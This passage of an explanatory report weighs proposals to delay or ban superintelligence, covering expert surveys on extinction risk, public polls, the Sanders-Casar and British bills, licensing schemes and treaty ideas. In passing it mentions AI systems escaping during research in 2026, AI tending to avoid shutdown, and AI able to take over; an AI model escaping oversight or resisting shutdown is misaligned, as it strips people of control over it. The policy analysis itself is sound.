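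Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could turn such a vague statement into policy. The Statement doesn't specify which scientists count, how many must agree or who decides whether they have. A petition can reasonably leave such details to legislators, but under a law without these details, the people in charge of the prohibition could keep it forever or lift it whenever they liked.

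To measure scientific consensus, a government could name a panel in advance, with members who come from several countries and have no stake in the result. It could ask each member how likely a particular system is to cause an existential catastrophe, and lift the prohibition only if at least nine in ten put the chance below 1 percent. Existing surveys are an imperfect guide to how the panel would vote because they ask about AI in general. Someone who fears AI might still trust a particular design after seeing the evidence for it.

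### What AI researchers think

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), and 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The experts fell into two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share subgoals such as avoiding shutdown. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this.

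But researchers who worry about catastrophe do not necessarily support a delay. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed 475 people, mostly academics, for a March 2025 report. About 70 percent opposed a proposal to halt research on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most tasks) until there were mechanisms to control it fully. That proposal is stricter than the Statement in some ways, since it would stop research on less capable AI and require full control. Even so, many scientists evidently want to continue their research while the safety problems remain unsolved.

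The largest survey to ask for probabilities dates from autumn 2023, when AI Impacts questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Different groups received different versions of the question.

| Chance that respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
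| The same outcome, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same outcome from AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The first two medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI to cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways put together. Different people answered each version, and mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Answers that vary this much can't show whether a risk is above or below 1 percent.

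The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. About 35 percent thought slower AI progress over the following five years would be best for humanity, 38 percent preferred faster progress, and the rest preferred the current pace.

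AI Impacts' earlier surveys produced similar medians. In 2016, a survey of 352 researchers found a median of 5 percent for an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI, and the 2022 and 2023 surveys found the same. AI changed enormously over those seven years. Researchers may have thought the danger stayed the same, or they may choose 5 percent when they mean "unlikely, but not negligible". All these answers predate the escapes of 2026.

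More discussion may not bring agreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, debate existential risks for several months, and paid them for persuasive arguments. At the end, the median AI expert still put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent. AI researchers have no tested theory like the one physicists used to assess colliders, so a consensus may have to wait for better science.

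While experts disagree about whether superintelligence is safe, the burden of proof largely decides what happens. Disagreement prolongs the delay if developers must wait for a consensus on safety, but lets them go ahead if a government may intervene only after scientists agree that superintelligence is dangerous. Requiring consensus on safety is better suited to an irreversible step, but it needs some protection against a consensus that forms for bad reasons. Many of the best-informed researchers work for the companies that want to build superintelligence, and some of the most worried have left those companies. An expert panel should therefore publish the evidence for its conclusion as well as the vote.

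### What the public would accept

Public support is easier to measure, but the result depends heavily on the question. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that 64 percent agreed with the institute's position and only 5 percent supported the status quo. The 64 percent included both people who wanted to wait until superhuman AI was proved safe and people who never wanted it. All of them would support a prohibition today, but some would still oppose lifting it after scientists were satisfied that the technology was safe.

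In January 2025, YouGov polled 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Of these, 87 percent favoured a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release, but only 60 percent favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. More than a quarter of the sample therefore seem to support a safety condition but not a ban.

Pollsters can also mention the drawbacks of restrictions. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked Americans whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Most said yes, but slower development is a mild description of the drawback. Someone with a serious illness might answer differently if asked about a delayed cure.

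| Pollster and date | Sample | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 American adults | Pause some AI research | 51% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Require proof of safety before release | 87% |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | The same people | Outlaw AI smarter than humans | 60% |
| Gallup, April and May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% |
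| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | Wait for proof of safety, or never build superhuman AI | 64% |

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, ran its 2023 poll shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. It found 51 percent in favour of a pause and 25 percent against. YouGov had found 58 to 61 percent in favour, and Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the difference. A few percentage points could decide whether a requirement for a bare majority was met, but would not matter if a large majority were required.

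Two of the poll sponsors in the table campaign for a prohibition, so a release condition should not rely on polls that either side commissions. An independent body could fix the wording years in advance. It could also repeat the question, because opinion can change quickly and nobody could undo the launch of a superintelligence after support collapsed. A poll of Americans would represent only about 4 percent of the world's population, even though a catastrophe would affect everyone. Ord argued in July 2026 that building superintelligence would be extraordinarily hard to justify if less than half of humanity wanted it, but nobody has yet polled a representative sample of humanity on the question.

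### The American and British bans

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on 23 September 2026 that combines a ban with a conditional delay. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. The summary gives no condition for ending the ban, which Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, describes as permanent. The penalties would be up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

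The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. This condition is procedural, like the one that ended the American pause on virus-enhancing research in 2017. The bill would therefore allow development of ordinary advanced AI to resume on fairly weak evidence, while superintelligence would stay banned whatever the evidence.

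ControlAI drew up the British bill, which Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced on 8 September 2026. ControlAI's earlier draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, shows in detail how such a ban might work. The draft defines a system as superintelligent if it can seriously damage national security because it is able to overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Anyone who intentionally or recklessly develops one could go to prison for life, and a company could have to pay £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

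The draft would also restrict much weaker systems. It lists four "precursor skills" that an AI might exercise without real human direction: hacking, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. If a developer's work materially improved one of these skills, the court would presume a substantial risk that the work could contribute to superintelligence. Training a model in Britain with hacking abilities like Astra's would probably trigger this presumption. The draft would also make it a crime to substantially automate AI research.

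A safety case would hardly help the developer of a superintelligence under this draft. Following a voluntary safety policy is no defence against a charge of intentional development. In a recklessness case, the court counts only precautions meant to prevent a superintelligence and disregards those meant to manage one. A developer could argue that its system is unable to overpower the authorities and so falls outside the definition. It would not help to show that the system could overpower them but can be trusted not to. The draft is therefore a ban, because no evidence about a superintelligence's intentions could end the restriction.

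But the draft does require regular reviews of its lesser powers. In an emergency, the Home Secretary could order a company to stop lawful work for at most six months at a time, and would have to give Parliament reasons for each renewal. The Home Secretary would also have to publish evidence, reviewed at least every six months, that the precautions for weaker systems were adequate and went no further than necessary. Adding a similar review to the main prohibition would bring it much closer to a conditional delay.

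Neither bill had become law by December 2026. Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* that bills from individual British MPs rarely pass without government support, and that the proposed American ban conflicts with the Trump administration's policy of promoting AI. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the British government called Sobel's bill the wrong approach, though more than 70 members of Parliament had asked the prime minister to back it. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that ministers were exploring narrower measures. Sobel's bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate, on 13 November.

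### Licences, emergency powers and a treaty

Other American legislators would leave superintelligence legal but regulate each powerful model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three such proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest on release, as it would delay each advanced model until its developer gets approval to release it. Its main weakness is that it starts at release, while both of OpenAI's 2026 escapes happened during research.

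The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties, and create an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Sara Jacobs, 2026). Developers could continue unless the government stopped them, so the government would bear the burden of proof for stopping a model. Celeste Maloy, the bill's one Republican sponsor, said companies should be able to show that they had "done their homework" before their systems went into wide use, which is closer to delaying a technology until its risk is shown to be low.

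The draft would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could make staged adoption compulsory. But Hashim and colleagues report that most of the measures would take 18 months to start. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, models will by then handle tasks 32 times as long as they do now. The third proposal, Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards.

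Yudkowsky and Soares would go much further than any of these bills. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they propose that an international authority monitor all powerful AI chips, and suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would also outlaw publishing research on more efficient AI methods. If a country built an unmonitored data centre and ignored warnings, other countries would have to be willing to destroy it.

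| Proposal, with its status in December 2026 | What it restricts | What would end the restriction | Who judges | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's ban (proposed) | Developing or deploying superintelligence | Only repeal | New federal agency and courts | Ban |
| Sanders and Casar's pause (same bill) | Developing advanced AI | A working agency with rules and reviews | New federal agency | Conditional delay with a procedural condition |
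| British bill, in ControlAI's draft (introduced, no government support) | Superintelligence, automated AI research and some dangerous skills | Only repeal | Home Secretary and courts | Ban |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Releasing advanced models | Approval of the model | Commerce Department regulator | Conditional delay for each model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Dangerous models, and possibly the pace of progress | The government's decision | Commerce Department regulator | Supervised permission with an emergency brake |
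| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty (no country has signed one) | Unmonitored chips and research towards superintelligence | No stated condition | International authority | In effect a ban |

None of these proposals includes both of the Statement's conditions. The two national bans do not specify a scientific finding that would end them, and the licensing bills do not require public consent to superintelligence. A legislature could include both conditions by prohibiting superintelligence until an independent panel approved a specific safety case and the legislature then voted to go ahead. The vote would also keep the prohibition from ending just because an agency had completed its process.

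### Objections to a legal ban

The most obvious drawback of delay is the loss of benefits. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes an answer in the House of Lords that mentions improvements in healthcare and action on the climate as opportunities from advanced AI. Supporters of a ban reply that narrower systems can provide much of this. Sobel told Parliament that AI promises vast benefits for science and medicine, but that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" and not a tool. The strength of this reply depends on the text of the law. The British draft could prevent AI from learning to defend computers as well as to attack them, because both require finding the same flaws. Its ban on automating AI research would also slow safety research that uses the same methods.

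Definitions of superintelligence vary. The Statement describes a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Sanders and Casar's ban sets a much lower threshold, covering a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The best models of 2026 might already meet that definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* bases its definition on whether a system can compromise national security, escape human oversight and upend international stability by itself.

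The same system can be legal under one of these definitions and illegal under the other. An AI that matched ordinary professionals at most office work but could not threaten the state would be illegal under the American bill and legal under the British definition. An AI that was brilliant at hacking but mediocre at everything else might be legal under the American bill and illegal under the British definition. Vagueness is a serious fault in a law that can send people to prison for decades. A limit on computing power would be clearer, but regulators would have to keep lowering it as better methods let developers build the same system with less. They could use computing power to decide which systems need a review, and leave the decision about each system to the panel.

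Politicians find foreign competition the hardest objection to answer. The British draft doesn't cover work done entirely abroad, so a company could avoid it by moving. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, and that Britain should ban superintelligence first and then recruit other countries. But a government that expects to stay in control, or considers the risk small, still has a reason to race. Both national bills would have their governments seek international agreements, which suggests that the sponsors know a national ban is not enough.

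A ban would also give its enforcers a lot of power. Under the British draft, inspectors could test a company's AI without letting the company watch or record the tests, partly to stop developers from training their systems to pass. An official could abuse this secrecy to favour one company over another. A government might also forbid everyone else to build superintelligence and then build it itself. The British draft guards against this by applying the ban to the Crown, meaning the state. Sanders and Casar's summary forbids any "person or entity" to build superintelligence but does not mention the armed forces. Without a ban, though, a few unelected company executives keep the power to decide whether to build superintelligence.

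### Calls at the United Nations and the prospects for a treaty

World leaders discussed AI at length when the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026. Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement* that the UN-backed scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling" after the Hugging Face attack. On the same day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing", and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

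Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted countries to go further and make companies "guarantee" that their systems are safe and controllable before developing them. No company could give a literal guarantee, so in practice such a licence would need a stated limit on the risk. In November, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His request does not require anyone to stop building AI in the meantime.

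Ord is more hopeful than these events suggest. In July 2026 he argued that a ban on superintelligence and a treaty between the United States and China are both possible. He thinks people doubt this because they assume the danger will always look as abstract as it does now. If AI improves gradually, he expects leaders to see what existing systems can do and start to fear for their own families and countries. He also expects a race for dominance to be dangerous even for the country in the lead, because if it were about to gain the ability to neutralise its rival's nuclear weapons, the rival would have a strong reason to attack first.

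Each side would have to check that the other was keeping the agreement. Ord's favourite precedent is from the Cold War, when the Americans and Soviets reduced their fleets of nuclear bombers by sawing planes in half and leaving the pieces where the other side's spy planes could see them. Countries could similarly destroy matching numbers of AI chips, inspect data centres or require chips that report their location. Undeclared chips are harder to verify than destroyed bombers, so inspectors would also need good records from the few companies that make advanced chips.

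Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause because people expect a pause to end by itself, whereas ending a moratorium takes a deliberate decision. He would require developers to meet ordinary standards of evidence before imposing a huge risk on strangers. A 1 percent chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. But he admits that a moratorium could cause a backlash or leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when it ends.

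Ord's hope for a treaty depends partly on there being time for American policy to change. His median date for AI that could take over the world if it wanted to is 2038, which is several presidential terms away, but he thinks it could come much sooner. If it arrives before January 2029, the president who rejected international governance in September will probably still be in office.
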